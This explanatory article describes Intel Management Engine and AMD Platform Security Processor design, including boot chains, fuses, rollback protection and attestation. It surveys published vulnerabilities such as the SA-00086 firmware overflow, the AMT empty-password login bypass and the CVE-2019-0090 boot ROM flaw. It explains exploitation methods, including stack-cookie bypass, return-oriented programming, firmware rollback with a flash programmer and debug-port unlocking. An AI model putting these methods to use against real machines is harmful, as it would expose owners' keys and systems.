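# Vulnerabilities in the Intel Management Engine and AMD Platform Security Processor, and what they predict for AI accelerators

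## What the Intel and AMD security processors do and what they protect

The Intel Management Engine (ME) and the AMD Platform Security Processor (PSP) are small processors, known generally as security processors, that the two companies have built into nearly all of their PC and server platforms for more than a decade. Each starts before the main processor and runs its own firmware, which is software that the manufacturer supplies and stores on the machine. They initialize the rest of the hardware and hold secret keys that the main processor cannot read. They can also sign statements about what the machine is running, and other computers can check those statements.

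This design requires a great deal of trust in the security processor. Wiping a computer and installing a new operating system leaves the security processor's firmware unchanged, and antivirus software on the main processor cannot read the security processor's private memory. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and firmware that must be sound for a security claim to hold, and the security processor belongs to the TCB of almost any security claim about a modern PC or server. AI accelerators, the chips on which companies train and run large AI models, also contain security processors. The flaws researchers have found in the ME and the PSP since 2017 therefore bear on how far anyone can rely on these accelerators.

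### Where they sit and what they do

The ME is part of the chipset, the companion chip that links the main processor to storage, network and peripherals. Intel has included it in nearly all its chipsets since 2008. Early versions used an ARC core, which is unrelated to Intel's main processors. Version 11, which arrived with the Skylake processors in 2015, changed both the core and the software. *TPM-FAIL* (2019), a paper on timing attacks, identifies the newer core as a 32-bit Quark, from the same x86 family as Intel's and AMD's main processors, and the operating system as MINIX 3, a small Unix-like system. Researchers found flaws in this generation that Intel disclosed in 2017 as SA-00086. Intel now calls the whole subsystem the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME).

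*Intel® Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel® CSME) Security* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022) is Intel's own account of what the ME does. The ME configures clocks and pins and loads firmware into other small controllers. One of these manages power, and the system cannot boot until the ME has patched that controller's firmware, so an owner who distrusts the ME cannot just remove it. On business machines the ME also runs Active Management Technology (AMT), which lets a company's IT staff control the keyboard, screen and power over the network, even when the computer is switched off, as long as it has electricity and a connection. The ME's security functions include copy protection for video and a firmware version of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard component that stores keys and records what the machine booted.

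The ME has between 512 and 1,920 kilobytes of private memory, too little for all its firmware. It keeps the rest in a region of main memory, which it treats as untrusted, so it encrypts what it stores there and checks it when reading it back. Descriptions differ on how much of the rest of main memory the ME can reach. Gehler and colleagues describe access to a limited number of interfaces, while the security expert Damien Zammit, a long-standing critic, stresses that the ME has full access to memory, undetected by the main cores. Zammit's description is probably the better starting point for estimating what a compromised ME could do.

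AMD introduced the PSP in 2013 and now calls it the AMD Secure Processor. It is an ARM core on the same piece of silicon as the main x86 cores. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) write in *Insecure Until Proven Updated* that the PSP can access the main processor's memory, but the main processor cannot access the PSP's. On AMD's Ryzen chips for desktops and laptops, the PSP starts the system and hosts a firmware TPM.

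On AMD's EPYC server chips, the PSP also manages the keys that encrypt virtual machines' memory, and much of the research on the PSP concerns this job. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, many to a server, and run them with host software called a hypervisor, which can ordinarily read all their memory. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), announced in 2016, encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. The PSP generates these keys and loads them into the memory controller over a path the hypervisor cannot use. SEV is designed to protect against a malicious hypervisor, which can still schedule the virtual machines and switch them off but is meant to see only ciphertext when it reads their memory. A later version, SEV-SNP, introduced with the third EPYC generation (code-named Milan), adds checks against memory tampering and protection against reinstalling old firmware.

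### One boot, from ROM to main processor

Both security processors decide what to run by checking digital signatures. The vendor uses a private key to sign a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the firmware changes. Only the holder of the private key can make a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, so the chip needs no secret for this check. It does need the right public key, so it checks the key against a hash stored in its boot ROM. The boot ROM is the first code the processor runs, and no update can change it because it is part of the silicon.

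On an AMD machine the sequence runs as follows, according to Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*:

1. The boot ROM reads AMD's root public key from the flash chip on the motherboard, the same chip that stores the BIOS (the main processor's startup firmware). It computes the key's SHA-256 hash and compares it with the value in the ROM.
2. If the two match, the boot ROM loads a second-stage bootloader from flash and checks its signature with that key.
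3. The bootloader sets up the chip and the main memory, the PSP copies the first BIOS code into that memory, and the x86 cores start.
4. The PSP then goes over to its long-term work. On Ryzen chips a small operating system with the firmware TPM takes the bootloader's place.

Buhren and colleagues observed this on first-generation EPYC servers, where the last step loads the SEV firmware. They attached a logic analyser to the flash chip, recorded what the PSP read and in what order, then altered one component at a time. When they altered the root key, the PSP read nothing more. When they altered the second stage, the PSP read a spare copy elsewhere in flash, and when they altered that copy too, the machine reset. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) confirmed the same procedure on every processor it analysed, except that Milan processors check the SEV firmware with a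 key inside the second stage instead of AMD's root key.

These checks cover the PSP's own firmware. The PSP also checks the BIOS if the computer's manufacturer has burned its own public key into the processor and made a signature compulsory. SEV-SNP does not rely on that BIOS check. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) sets out a threat model in which the BIOS may be as malicious as the hypervisor.

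Intel's chain starts in much the same way. The public key travels with the ME firmware, and the boot ROM compares the key's hash with one stored in the ROM before using the key to check the signature. Intel signs each major generation with new keys, and a setting in the chip determines which key is active, so firmware signed with Intel's debugging key will not run on a production chip. The boot ROM then passes control to the ROM Boot Extension, which does early setup that Intel wants to be able to update. The extension loads the power controller's patch while the main processor is still in reset, then checks and starts the ME's operating system, which checks the drivers and applications.

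Intel has a separate chain of checks for the main processor, called Boot Guard, which computer manufacturers can choose to enable. The processor contains the hash of a public key for an Intel startup module, and it checks the module against that key before running it. Boot Guard then checks the first part of the BIOS, the initial boot block, against the computer manufacturer's key. Intel's checks end there. *Intel® Boot Guard* points out that the initial boot block has to check the rest of the BIOS, so a manufacturer that writes this block carelessly leaves everything after it unprotected.

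### Fuses, version counters and rollback

Chips must store the settings and hashes in these chains where software cannot rewrite them. They use fuses, which are one-time-programmable bits that cannot be restored once burned. Intel's chipsets have two sets of fuses. Intel burns the chip's secret keys and the choice of active signing key into one set at the factory. The computer manufacturer burns the hash of its public key and its Boot Guard policy into the other set before it ships the machine.

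Secret keys in fuses need protection from the firmware as well as from outsiders. Gehler and colleagues describe how the ME protects the chipset key, its most important key, from which nearly all the others derive. Intel generates this key at random for each chip and encrypts it with a hardware key shared by the whole chipset family before burning it into the fuses. Anyone who read the fuses out of the silicon would therefore get only ciphertext. At every start, the boot ROM fetches the encrypted key, locks those fuses until the next reset, decrypts the key and derives working keys from it. It then erases the original before any updatable firmware runs. Hasarfaty and Moyal (2019), in *Behind the Scenes of Intel Security and Manageability Engine*, add that when someone opens the chip's debug port, the keys in the fuses become unavailable and the hardware clears the ME's memory. A firmware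 flaw should therefore expose at most the derived keys. These protections assume a sound boot ROM, which is the only code Intel cannot repair.

Signatures confirm who made a piece of firmware, not whether it has flaws, and they do not expire. After Intel or AMD fixes a flaw, the flawed version still has a valid signature, and a boot ROM that checks only signatures will run it. Installing that version to bring the flaw back is called a rollback.

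The usual defence against rollback is a security version number (SVN), a counter that the vendor raises only when an update fixes a security flaw. On Intel machines, the new firmware burns its SVN into fuses. Early in each later boot, the ME compares the SVN of the firmware in flash with the one in the fuses and blocks the firmware from booting if its SVN is lower. Intel first offered this in version 12 of the ME as an option that the computer manufacturer controls, so a machine may not use the mechanism even if its chip has it. Buhren and colleagues found no rollback prevention on AMD's first-generation EPYC.

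Keys can also depend on the SVN, so that old firmware cannot obtain the new firmware's secrets even if it runs. Intel's Alder Lake platform derives such keys with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For firmware with SVN *s*, a number from 1 to 64, the boot ROM applies the function 65 − *s* times. Firmware with SVN 3 therefore receives a key that has gone through 62 rounds. One more round gives the key for SVN 2, which the firmware needs to read data that its predecessor stored. The firmware cannot obtain the key for SVN 4, which has gone through only 61 rounds, because that would require reversing the function.

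### Refusing code and reporting code

The checks described so far are secure boot, in which each stage starts the next one only if its signature is valid. With attestation, the machine may run whatever code it has, but it records what that code was and reports the record to someone else, who decides whether to accept it.

A TPM keeps its record in registers that software can extend but not overwrite. Before a component runs, the component ahead of it computes its hash and sends that to the TPM, which calculates

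new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the component),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means that the two inputs are joined end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order. Malicious code that starts late in the boot cannot remove its own entry, because that would require undoing H, and only a reset of the TPM sets the register back to zero. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, relies on this record. In its default mode the TPM releases the disk key only if the registers hold the values of a normal boot.

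A cloud customer needs the same assurance remotely, and gets it from an attestation report, a signed statement from the chip about which firmware and software it is running. The chip signs the report with an endorsement key, a private key unique to that chip and certified by the vendor. (In some designs the endorsement key signs other keys, which then sign the reports.) Under SEV-SNP, the report contains a hash of the virtual machine's initial memory and processor state, the SVNs of the firmware beneath it, an identifier for the chip, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill with any data. A customer typically sends a random number and checks that it appears in those 64 bytes, to rule out an old report. The customer then verifies the signature through AMD's certificates up to AMD's root key, and compares the hash and the SVNs with the expected values. The first SEV generations used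 a fixed endorsement key, the CEK, while SEV-SNP uses one that changes with the firmware version, the VCEK.

To protect privacy, Intel's ME up to version 14 signed with Enhanced Privacy ID, a scheme in which many chips share one public key but each has its own private key. A verifier can tell that a genuine member of the group signed, but not which one. From version 15, the boot ROM instead issues a certificate to the ME's firmware, which uses it to certify keys for its applications.

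Attestation identifies code but does not establish that the code is safe. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) note in *AMD SEV-SNP* that a virtual machine with a backdoor still produces a correct hash, and that the hash does not cover anything the virtual machine loads after launch. The customer must know which hashes belong to good software.

Secure boot and attestation also fail differently. A secure boot failure lets an attacker run unauthorised code on that machine. If an endorsement key leaks, whoever obtains it can sign a report about software that never ran, even on hardware with no protection, and the report will pass all the customer's checks. A secure boot failure can also lead to a key leak, because code that takes over a security processor is often in a good position to extract the keys inside it.

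### Three attackers

How much a flaw matters depends on who can reach it. The least powerful attacker considered here can only send messages to the machine over the network. This attacker can reach a security processor directly only if the processor itself answers network traffic, as the ME does when AMT is in use.

An attacker with administrator rights on the host controls the operating system or the hypervisor. This attacker may be a rogue employee of a cloud company or malware that has gained those rights, and can send commands to the security processor through the interfaces that drivers use. On many servers, the attacker can also rewrite the flash chip without physical access, through the manufacturer's update tool or the separate controller that data centres use for remote maintenance. Shen and Qin assume an attacker with all of these abilities.

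An attacker with physical possession, whether the owner or a thief, can open the case, clip a programmer onto the flash chip and write anything to it. They can also use fault injection, which means physically disturbing a chip, for example with a brief voltage drop, so that it skips or corrupts a check. Jacob and colleagues attacked AMD's firmware TPM this way, with a stolen laptop in mind. Their equipment cost about $195, and they estimated that an attacker would need the laptop for two to three hours.

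A cloud company both runs the hypervisor and owns the hardware. According to Asad and colleagues, SEV-SNP is designed to protect customers from the company's hypervisor, but it assumes that the company will not physically attack the chips. Customers who suspect their provider must therefore still trust it with physical access to the servers.

Suppose Intel has fixed a serious flaw in the ME's firmware and a laptop has the update. An attacker on the network can no longer exploit the flaw because they have no way to reinstall the old version. An administrator can try to reinstall it through the normal update interface, but the ME's current firmware blocks the downgrade. The physical owner can bypass that interface by writing the old version directly to the flash chip. Unless the laptop's manufacturer enabled the SVN check in the fuses, the boot ROM accepts the old version because its signature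 is valid, and the flaw returns.

First-generation EPYC server chips have no rollback check. Buhren and colleagues point out that on some motherboards an administrator can write an altered image to flash remotely, because the update mechanism either does not check signatures or lets the administrator turn the check off. The administrator then doesn't need the flash programmer that the laptop's owner did, and can expose customers whose virtual machines run on that server.

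## Code execution in Intel's signed firmware: SA-00086

A signature shows only who released the firmware, so an attacker who can exploit a flaw in Intel's signed code does not need Intel's private key. Intel's advisory SA-00086, published in November 2017, covers the best-documented case, which was not the first successful attack on the ME or the software that runs on it.

### The 2009 rootkit and the 2017 login bypass

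Intel numbers the privilege levels of its main processors as rings, with applications in ring 3 and the operating system's kernel in ring 0. Security researchers extended the numbering downwards to ring -1 for hypervisors and ring -2 for System Management Mode, a hidden mode in which the main processor runs firmware code. In *Introducing Ring -3 Rootkits*, Tereshkin and Wojtczuk (2009) assigned ring -3 to the ME and showed how malware could hide there.

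Tereshkin and Wojtczuk attacked the Q35 chipset, whose ME kept its running code in the top 16 megabytes of main memory. The chipset hid this region from the main processor, but it also had a remapping feature, which lets the processor reach memory that would otherwise be inaccessible because its addresses are reserved for devices. They set the remapping to cover the ME's region, which let the operating system read and rewrite the ME's code. They then altered a function that the ME called often, even with AMT switched off in the BIOS. These machines accepted only signed firmware updates, but that didn't prevent the attack because it changed the copy of the code in memory, not the one on the flash chip.

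A BIOS update fixed the vulnerability, but malware could undo the fix by reinstalling the older BIOS, which required one extra reboot and no consent from the user. The newer Q45 chipset resisted the attack, and Intel later added the encryption and page checks that now protect the ME's share of main memory.

The work also showed a limit on what a compromised ME can reach. The rootkit could access the host's memory except for the Xen hypervisor's own, which Xen protected with VT-d, Intel's hardware for restricting which memory a device can access. The rootkit could still force a reboot from a virtual CD-ROM and infect the system from there.

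The 2017 flaw, CVE-2017-5689, was in the login to AMT, the ME's remote management software. *Intel AMT vulnerability. Life after CVE-2017-5689* (2017), from Embedi, the security company whose researchers found the flaw, explains the mistake. When someone logs in, AMT sends the browser a challenge, and the browser answers with a hash computed from the challenge and the password. AMT computes the same hash and compares the two. Intel's code compared only as many characters as the browser's answer contained, when it should have used the length of AMT's own hash. If the answer was empty, the code compared zero characters, found no difference, and logged the visitor in as administrator.

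Intel (2017) rated the flaw critical and listed AMT firmware from version 6 to 11.6 as affected. An attacker could use every AMT feature available to an IT department, including booting the machine from an image of their choice, but the flaw did not let them run new code inside the ME. Intel said that consumer PCs and data-centre servers running its server version of the firmware were not affected. On 2 May 2017, a day after the advisory, the search engine Shodan listed 6,378 internet addresses with AMT. Embedi points out that many more are inside company networks, which Shodan cannot scan. According to Intruder's *CVE-2017-5689*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in January 2022.

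### What SA-00086 covers

Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies reported a new flaw to Intel on 27 June 2017. Unlike the AMT bypass, it let an attacker run arbitrary code on the ME. Intel then did its own review of the firmware and published the combined results on 20 November. The advisory (Intel, 2017) covers three versions of the firmware: the ME proper for PCs, Server Platform Services (SPS) for servers, and the Trusted Execution Engine (TXE) for tablets and other low-power devices. It lists eight vulnerabilities, with severity scores on a standard scale that runs to 10. Several of the eight are the same flaw in different versions.

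| Flaw | Identifier and affected firmware | Access required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows that allow arbitrary code | CVE-2017-5705 (ME 11.0 to 11.20), CVE-2017-5706 (SPS 4.0), CVE-2017-5707 (TXE 3.0) | Local | 8.2 |
| Processes reaching privileged content without authorisation | CVE-2017-5708 (ME 11.0 to 11.20), CVE-2017-5709 (SPS 4.0), CVE-2017-5710 (TXE 3.0) | Local | 7.5 |
| Buffer overflows in AMT | CVE-2017-5711 (ME 6 to 11.20) | Local | 6.7 |
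| Buffer overflow in AMT | CVE-2017-5712 (ME 6 to 11.20) | Network, with an administrator's login | 7.2 |

Intel credits Ermolov and Goryachy with the initial finding behind the three flaws in the first row. These three flaws are the most serious, and they affect the sixth to eighth generations of Core processors, several Xeon families, the Atom C3000, and the Apollo Lake chips for small devices. The advisory also lists the first five Core generations, but only because business versions of their firmware share AMT code with ME version 11. Intel no longer supported ME versions 6 and 7 and planned no update for them.

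Intel warned that a successful attacker could impersonate the ME, which would undermine attestation, and could run code that neither the user nor the operating system would see. A firmware update stops the flaw from exposing more keys but cannot secure keys that have already leaked, so Intel told owners to update a second piece of software, which fetches replacement keys from Intel's servers. According to Gehler and colleagues, later machines up to version 14 obtain a new attestation key and a new TPM certificate this way, and Intel eventually revokes the old ones. From version 15, the boot ROM can issue the replacements without a connection to Intel.

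### The overflow in the startup module

Outsiders could barely read ME 11's code before 2017 because Intel compressed it with secret tables. The Positive Technologies team reconstructed the tables. The move to an x86 core also helped researchers, who already had good tools for analysing x86 programs.

In their 2017 Black Hat Europe talk, *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer*, Ermolov and Goryachy explain how they chose where to look for vulnerabilities. Intel signs nearly everything the ME uses, and the signature checks were hard to bypass. The researchers found bugs in the code that parses signed data, but exploiting them required Intel's private key. They also considered a fake flash chip that would supply genuine data during the signature check and different data afterwards, but this would fail because the ME verifies data again whenever it rereads it.

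An attacker who can't change the ME's signed code can still try to change the data that Intel doesn't sign. The ME keeps a small file system in flash, and computer manufacturers use an Intel tool to put their own settings in some of the files. One of these unsigned files configures the Trace Hub, a component that collects debugging information. The BringUp (BUP) module reads this file. BUP is the first process that the ME's kernel starts, and it initialises the platform before launching the other processes.

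The error in BUP is a stack buffer overflow. The function that sets up the Trace Hub reserves a fixed amount of space for the file on the stack, the memory area where a program keeps its temporary data. It then gets the file's size and reads that many bytes without checking that they fit, so a file that is too long overwrites the memory beyond that space. BUP's code was genuine, so the signature check correctly accepted it, but the signature didn't cover the file.

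Intel had built in a standard defence against this kind of overflow, called a stack cookie. The stack also holds the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when a function ends, and an attacker who can change it can redirect the program. The ME places a random number, the cookie, between the function's data and the return address, so an overflow that reaches the address must first overwrite the cookie. When the function ends, the ME checks the cookie and stops the process if it has changed.

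The cookie itself was sound, since it came from a hardware random number generator and the ME would not start if the generator failed. But the ME checked the cookie only at the end of the function, and an attacker could take control sooner. Intel had put each thread's private bookkeeping data, known as thread-local storage, at the bottom of the thread's stack, where the overflow could reach it. That data included a pointer that the file-reading code used to work out where to write. The code read the file in small blocks, so an early block could overwrite the pointer and a later block would then go to an address the attacker chose. This let the attacker change a return address directly, before the ME checked the cookie.

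The ME did not randomise its memory layout, so an attacker knew which addresses to target. It did block execution of anything stored on the stack, so the attacker could not run code directly from the oversized file. Ermolov and Goryachy got around this with return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of code already in the program. Their attack therefore began by running Intel's own signed code in an order Intel never intended.

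The flaw was especially serious because it was in BUP, which could create processes and was responsible for checking the modules it loaded. The ME gives each process a fixed list of rights, but a process that could create others could give them more rights than it had itself. Using code fragments they found in BUP, the researchers loaded their own module and started it with the highest privileges.

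### Control of the ME and its debug port

The researchers used this control to open the chipset's debug port, which uses JTAG, a standard interface for inspecting and controlling a chip's circuits. Intel (2020), in a paper on a later ME flaw, explains that full JTAG access normally requires a token that Intel has signed for one particular chip. The ME's firmware checks the token, so attackers who control the firmware can skip the check.

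Ermolov and Goryachy could use the port to step through the ME's code and read the memory of every process and of the kernel. The written version of *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* counts about 50 devices inside the chipset that only the ME can fully access. They also report that they bypassed Boot Guard, extracted keys that the ME uses for integrity and confidentiality, and enabled AMT on a machine sold without it.

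They also copied the boot ROM, so outsiders could now study its code. That code has its own flaw, CVE-2019-0090, which the next section covers. The open debug port does not by itself expose the chipset key.

How much of the main processor's memory a compromised ME can access depends on the machine's configuration. Intel maintained in a 2020 paper that a properly configured VT-d stops the ME from reading that memory. Tereshkin and Wojtczuk's experience with Xen supports this, but their virtual CD-ROM trick also shows why protection that starts late in the boot is less reassuring against the ME, which starts first.

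### Who could reach the flaw

An attacker has to get the oversized file into the ME's region of the flash chip, which Intel recommends that manufacturers lock before they ship a machine. If the region is locked, the attacker needs to attach a programmer to the chip, according to Intel's support page for the advisory. Otherwise, anyone who controls the operating system's kernel can write the file.

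However, the paper by Ermolov and Goryachy reports that many manufacturers fail to block access to the region, and it lists ways around the lock. An attacker can exploit a flaw in the BIOS, because the BIOS can send the ME a request to open the region for writing. An attacker can also get around the lock if the manufacturer forgot to take the machine out of its factory mode.

An attack over the network was possible under narrower conditions. AMT had to be active, and the attacker needed its password or the May 2017 login bypass. The BIOS had to have an option to make the flash chip writable, and no BIOS password could be set. The attacker could then use AMT's remote keyboard to change that option. On such a machine, the bypass would have given a network attacker without the AMT password the access that an SA-00086 attack otherwise required a local administrator account or a flash programmer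 to obtain.

### Why the update did not end the matter

Intel's update removed the overflow, but the boot ROM did not check the firmware's version, so reinstalling older firmware could bring the overflow back. Embedi's researchers found that the normal update route blocks a downgrade only if Intel has raised the security version number (SVN) between the two versions. Writing the old version directly to flash avoids that check.

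The ability to reinstall old firmware mattered more for SA-00086 than it would for most flaws, because anyone able to exploit the overflow could already write to the ME's part of the flash chip and so could put the old firmware back. For those attackers, the update added little more than an extra step. A locked flash region was the better defence against malware with administrator rights, but nothing on these machines kept out a patient attacker with a flash programmer. The update did more against CVE-2017-5712, which an attacker with an AMT login could exploit without writing to flash.

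Ermolov and Goryachy also examined the fixed firmware and found the thread-local storage in the same place. Intel had fixed the one function but kept the memory layout that let an exploit bypass the stack cookie, so another overflow of the same type could have used the same method.

The lasting remedy for rollback is the SVN check against the fuses, which only some chipsets support, according to Intel's 2020 paper. The Skylake and Kaby Lake chipsets don't, and neither does Lewisburg, the chipset for Xeon Scalable servers. These run the generation of firmware in which Ermolov and Goryachy found the overflow, and no update can give them the check. Apollo Lake, which runs TXE 3.0, does support it, but only if the manufacturer enabled it in the factory and wrote a BIOS that supports it. Starting with the Cannon Lake generation of chipsets, which run version 12, manufacturers don't need to enable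 the check in the factory, but the BIOS must still support it.

A capable machine can therefore ship without the protection. A motherboard manual on ManualsLib lists it as a BIOS setting that, once switched on, blocks any firmware with a lower SVN than a version that has already run successfully. Lenovo added the protection to some ThinkPad models under a vulnerability number of its own, listed in Checkmarx's *CVE-2020-8336*, so at least one large manufacturer came to treat its absence as a flaw. In version 15, Intel also moved the check from the updatable ROM Boot Extension into the boot ROM, according to Gehler and colleagues.

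Their paper describes other changes that would have obstructed the 2017 attack at several points:

- Since version 12, BUP can no longer create processes. It has also lost access to the root keys, the attestation key and the debug hardware. Intel now fixes every process's rights when it builds the firmware.
- Version 15 keeps a protected second copy of return addresses, known as a shadow stack, which is meant to expose the kind of tampering that return-oriented programming relies on. It also randomises where the stack and other writable data sit in memory.
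- Version 16 compares the size of the destination with the amount of data before standard copying functions run, which is aimed directly at overflows.

The change to BUP is probably the most valuable of these, because it limits the damage from undiscovered bugs. Intel acknowledges that before the change, an attacker who took over BUP could create a component with any privilege and reach the secrets in the file system. These changes don't help the machines in the 2017 advisory that run version 11.

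### Switching the ME off

Some owners would prefer to have no ME, but the machine cannot boot without it, so enthusiasts have for years tried to delete as much of its firmware as possible. In August 2017 Ermolov and Goryachy described a neater method in Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*. They had noticed a setting labelled "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable" in the configuration files of Intel's tools. When they switched it on, the ME stopped responding to commands from the operating system.

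The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) reported that High Assurance Platform is a security programme of the US National Security Agency. Intel confirmed the connection, saying that it had added the setting at the request of equipment manufacturers whose customer was evaluating the programme. Intel also said that it had done only limited testing of the setting and did not officially support it.

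Whether the HAP bit protects against SA-00086 depends on when it takes effect. After the kernel starts BUP, BUP reads its configuration and works out which mode the machine is in. It then sets the clocks, prepares Boot Guard, waits for the main processor to start, initialises the ME's internal hardware, and waits for the BIOS to report that main memory is ready. The HAP bit takes effect only after these steps. BUP would normally launch the remaining processes at this point, but with the bit set it stays in a loop until the machine is restarted or shut down.

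The flawed module, BUP, therefore runs before the HAP bit takes effect, because it is needed to start the main processor. Positive Technologies concluded that the bit protects against flaws in everything except the boot ROM and the four components needed to reach that loop, one of which is BUP. Ermolov and Goryachy said at Black Hat that HAP did not protect against CVE-2017-5705 and its two counterparts. The enthusiasts' deletion tool, me_cleaner, has the same limitation because it must leave BUP in place.

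The setting still helps a good deal against attacks over the network. BUP never launches AMT in this mode, so attackers should be unable to exploit flaws in AMT, including the 2017 login bypass. The setting does little against someone with a flash programmer. The researchers also found that the bit changes a Boot Guard setting, but they could not determine what that setting controls.

### The advisories of 2025 and 2026

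Intel continues to find and fix flaws in the ME and AMT. The table below draws on three advisories: SA-01280 from August 2025 (summarised in GCVE's *CVE-2025-20037*, 2025), SA-01315 from February 2026 (Intel, 2026) and SA-01427 from August 2026 (Intel, 2026).

| Advisory | Flaw | Access required | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-01280 | ME: data can change between a check and its use | Privileged user on the machine | Higher privileges |
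| SA-01315 | AMT: writing beyond the end of a buffer | Network, no login | Denial of service |
| SA-01315 | AMT: use of an empty pointer in the kernel | Network, no login | Denial of service |
| SA-01315 | ME: reading beyond the end of a buffer in the kernel | Privileged user on the machine | Leaked data |
| SA-01427 | AMT: missing checks on input | Network, no login | Denial of service |
| SA-01427 | AMT: sensitive data written to a log | Network, privileged login | Leaked data |
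| SA-01427 | AMT: improper initialisation | Privileged user on the machine | Leaked data |

Memory-handling errors still occur after eight years and several generations of hardening: the out-of-bounds write in SA-01315 is in the same broad class as the 2017 overflow. The flaw in SA-01280 is of the type that Ermolov and Goryachy looked for, but did not find, when they considered using a fake flash chip. Five of the seven flaws are in AMT, which has to interpret messages from unknown senders on the network, so a machine that doesn't use AMT avoids most of them.

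The stated consequences are milder than in 2017. Attackers without a login can cause a denial of service, but they need privileged access to obtain data or gain more privileges. None of the seven flaws requires physical possession of the machine. Only SA-01280 allows an attacker to gain privileges, and CISA's August 2025 assessment recorded no exploitation of it. Intel employees found all six flaws in the two 2026 advisories, which suggests that the internal reviews Intel stepped up after 2017 are working.

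Intel assessed these consequences itself, and its advisories give too little detail for outsiders to check them. An out-of-bounds write can sometimes let an attacker take control of a program as well as crash it. Intel's newer defences make that harder, but SA-01315 also lists machines with version 11 firmware, which lack most of those defences.

Intel's advisory SA-01427 still lists Skylake machines, which date from 2015, and Intel fixed two of the advisory's AMT flaws for them in August 2026. Even after that update, someone with a flash programmer can roll the firmware back to a release from early 2017.

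## Flaws in Intel's boot ROM and the keys beneath it

Intel could repair SA-00086 because the faulty code was in flash, where an update could replace it. A mistake in the ME's boot ROM lasts as long as the chip, and it can expose the chipset key, which the boot ROM handles before any updatable firmware runs. CVE-2019-0090 is a mistake of this kind. (AMD's boot ROMs have had flaws too, which a later section covers.)

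### An unprotected moment at startup

Intel's chipsets contain several small controllers besides the ME, for jobs such as audio and motion sensing. Some of them can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the ME's private memory without going through its processor. A hardware unit called the IOMMU restricts which parts of that memory each controller can reach.

Intel (2020) explained in a white paper that the IOMMU is off whenever the ME comes out of a reset. The Register's *'Unfixable' boot ROM security flaw in millions of Intel chips* (2020) reproduced the summary by Positive Technologies of what the boot ROM does in the meantime. The two accounts give this sequence:

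1. The ME leaves reset because someone has switched the machine on, or because the ME is restarting or waking from a low-power state.
2. The boot ROM starts. It sets up page tables in the ME's private memory, which tell the processor where to find its code and data, and begins using them.
3. The boot ROM then turns on the IOMMU. Until that point, for less than a thousandth of a second, a controller with DMA access can read the ME's memory and write to it.
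4. A malicious controller that alters the page tables in this time can take over the boot ROM's execution, with the highest privileges in the ME.

The researchers said they had noticed the problem just by reading the documentation. Exploiting it was harder, because an attacker needs control of a suitable controller at exactly the right moment. The white paper lists three ways to get that control: exploit a flaw in the controller's firmware, obtain DMA access directly, or install new controller firmware on a machine whose manufacturer skipped a step called End of Manufacturing. That step locks the flash chip's access settings. It also makes the ME read the manufacturer's key hash from fuses instead of from a substitute in flash that anyone with a flash programmer can edit.

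Positive Technologies used a machine that had not gone through this step. Its Cannon Point chipset runs version 12 of the ME. The researchers put the hash of their own public key in the flash chip, loaded their own firmware into the sensor controller, and reached the ME's memory before the IOMMU came on.

### Intel's advisory and workaround

Intel (2019) disclosed the flaw on 14 May 2019 in advisory SA-00213, alongside twelve others. The entry describes insufficient access control that someone with physical access could exploit, rates its severity 7.1 out of 10, and doesn't mention the boot ROM. An Intel partner had found the flaw before Mark Ermolov, Dmitry Sklyarov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies reported it.

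Chips from the Ice Lake generation onward have the IOMMU on by default. For older chips, Intel used the ME's updatable firmware to protect the boot ROM. On Cannon Point machines, before the ME restarts or goes to sleep, the updated firmware blocks the other controllers' access to the ME's memory. It lifts the block once the IOMMU is on again. The firmware has to set the block in advance because only the boot ROM is running while the memory is vulnerable. The workaround also depends on the power controller's firmware, which manages these restarts.

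### What the chipset key protects

Each chip has its own chipset key, but the key that encrypts it in the fuses, called the fuse encryption key, is the same in every chip of a generation. Some coverage of the flaw blurred this distinction, but it determines how far the damage from a leak can spread. The white paper lists the keys that the boot ROM derives from the chipset key:

| Derived key | Purpose |
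|---|---|
| Wrapping key and memory guard key | Encrypt other keys held in the ME's memory |
| Suspend key | Protects the ME's saved state while it sleeps |
| Intel root key | Produces the keys that protect the ME's stored data |
| IVB root key | Protects the integrity checks on firmware modules |
| Provisioning key | Lets the ME collect a new attestation key from Intel |
| PTT EK root key | Produces the endorsement key of Intel's firmware TPM |

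The integrity checks let the ME start faster, but an attacker who has a machine's key for these checks can forge any of its ME firmware modules. Positive Technologies' analysis, translated on prog.world as *Intel x86 Root of Trust*, compared this to a leak of Intel's private signing key that affects only one computer.

If one chip's keys leak, Intel can revoke that chip's attestation key without affecting other owners. Losing the fuse encryption key is worse because an attacker who extracts it from one chip can decrypt the fuse contents of every chip in that generation. Intel can't replace this key in chips already sold, since the hardware computes it from values fixed in the logic and the boot ROM. Revoking the attestation keys of every chip that shares it would harm owners whose keys never leaked.

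However, the fuse encryption key alone is not enough to forge a machine's identity. Under Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), the attestation scheme of the affected chips, the ME's final signing key depends on an EPID private key and the chipset key, both stored encrypted in the fuses. An attacker needs the encrypted fuse contents of a genuine chip as well as the fuse encryption key for its generation, unless they can control the boot ROM while it decrypts the secrets. The attacker could then sign attestation reports on any computer, and a verifier would accept them as coming from a genuine chip. EPID signatures are anonymous, which would make the fraud harder to notice. The attacker couldn't forge an identity for a chip that Intel never made, because Intel issues each chip's EPID key. According to Gehler and colleagues, the fuses no longer contain an EPID key from Alder Lake onwards.

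### The 2020 warning

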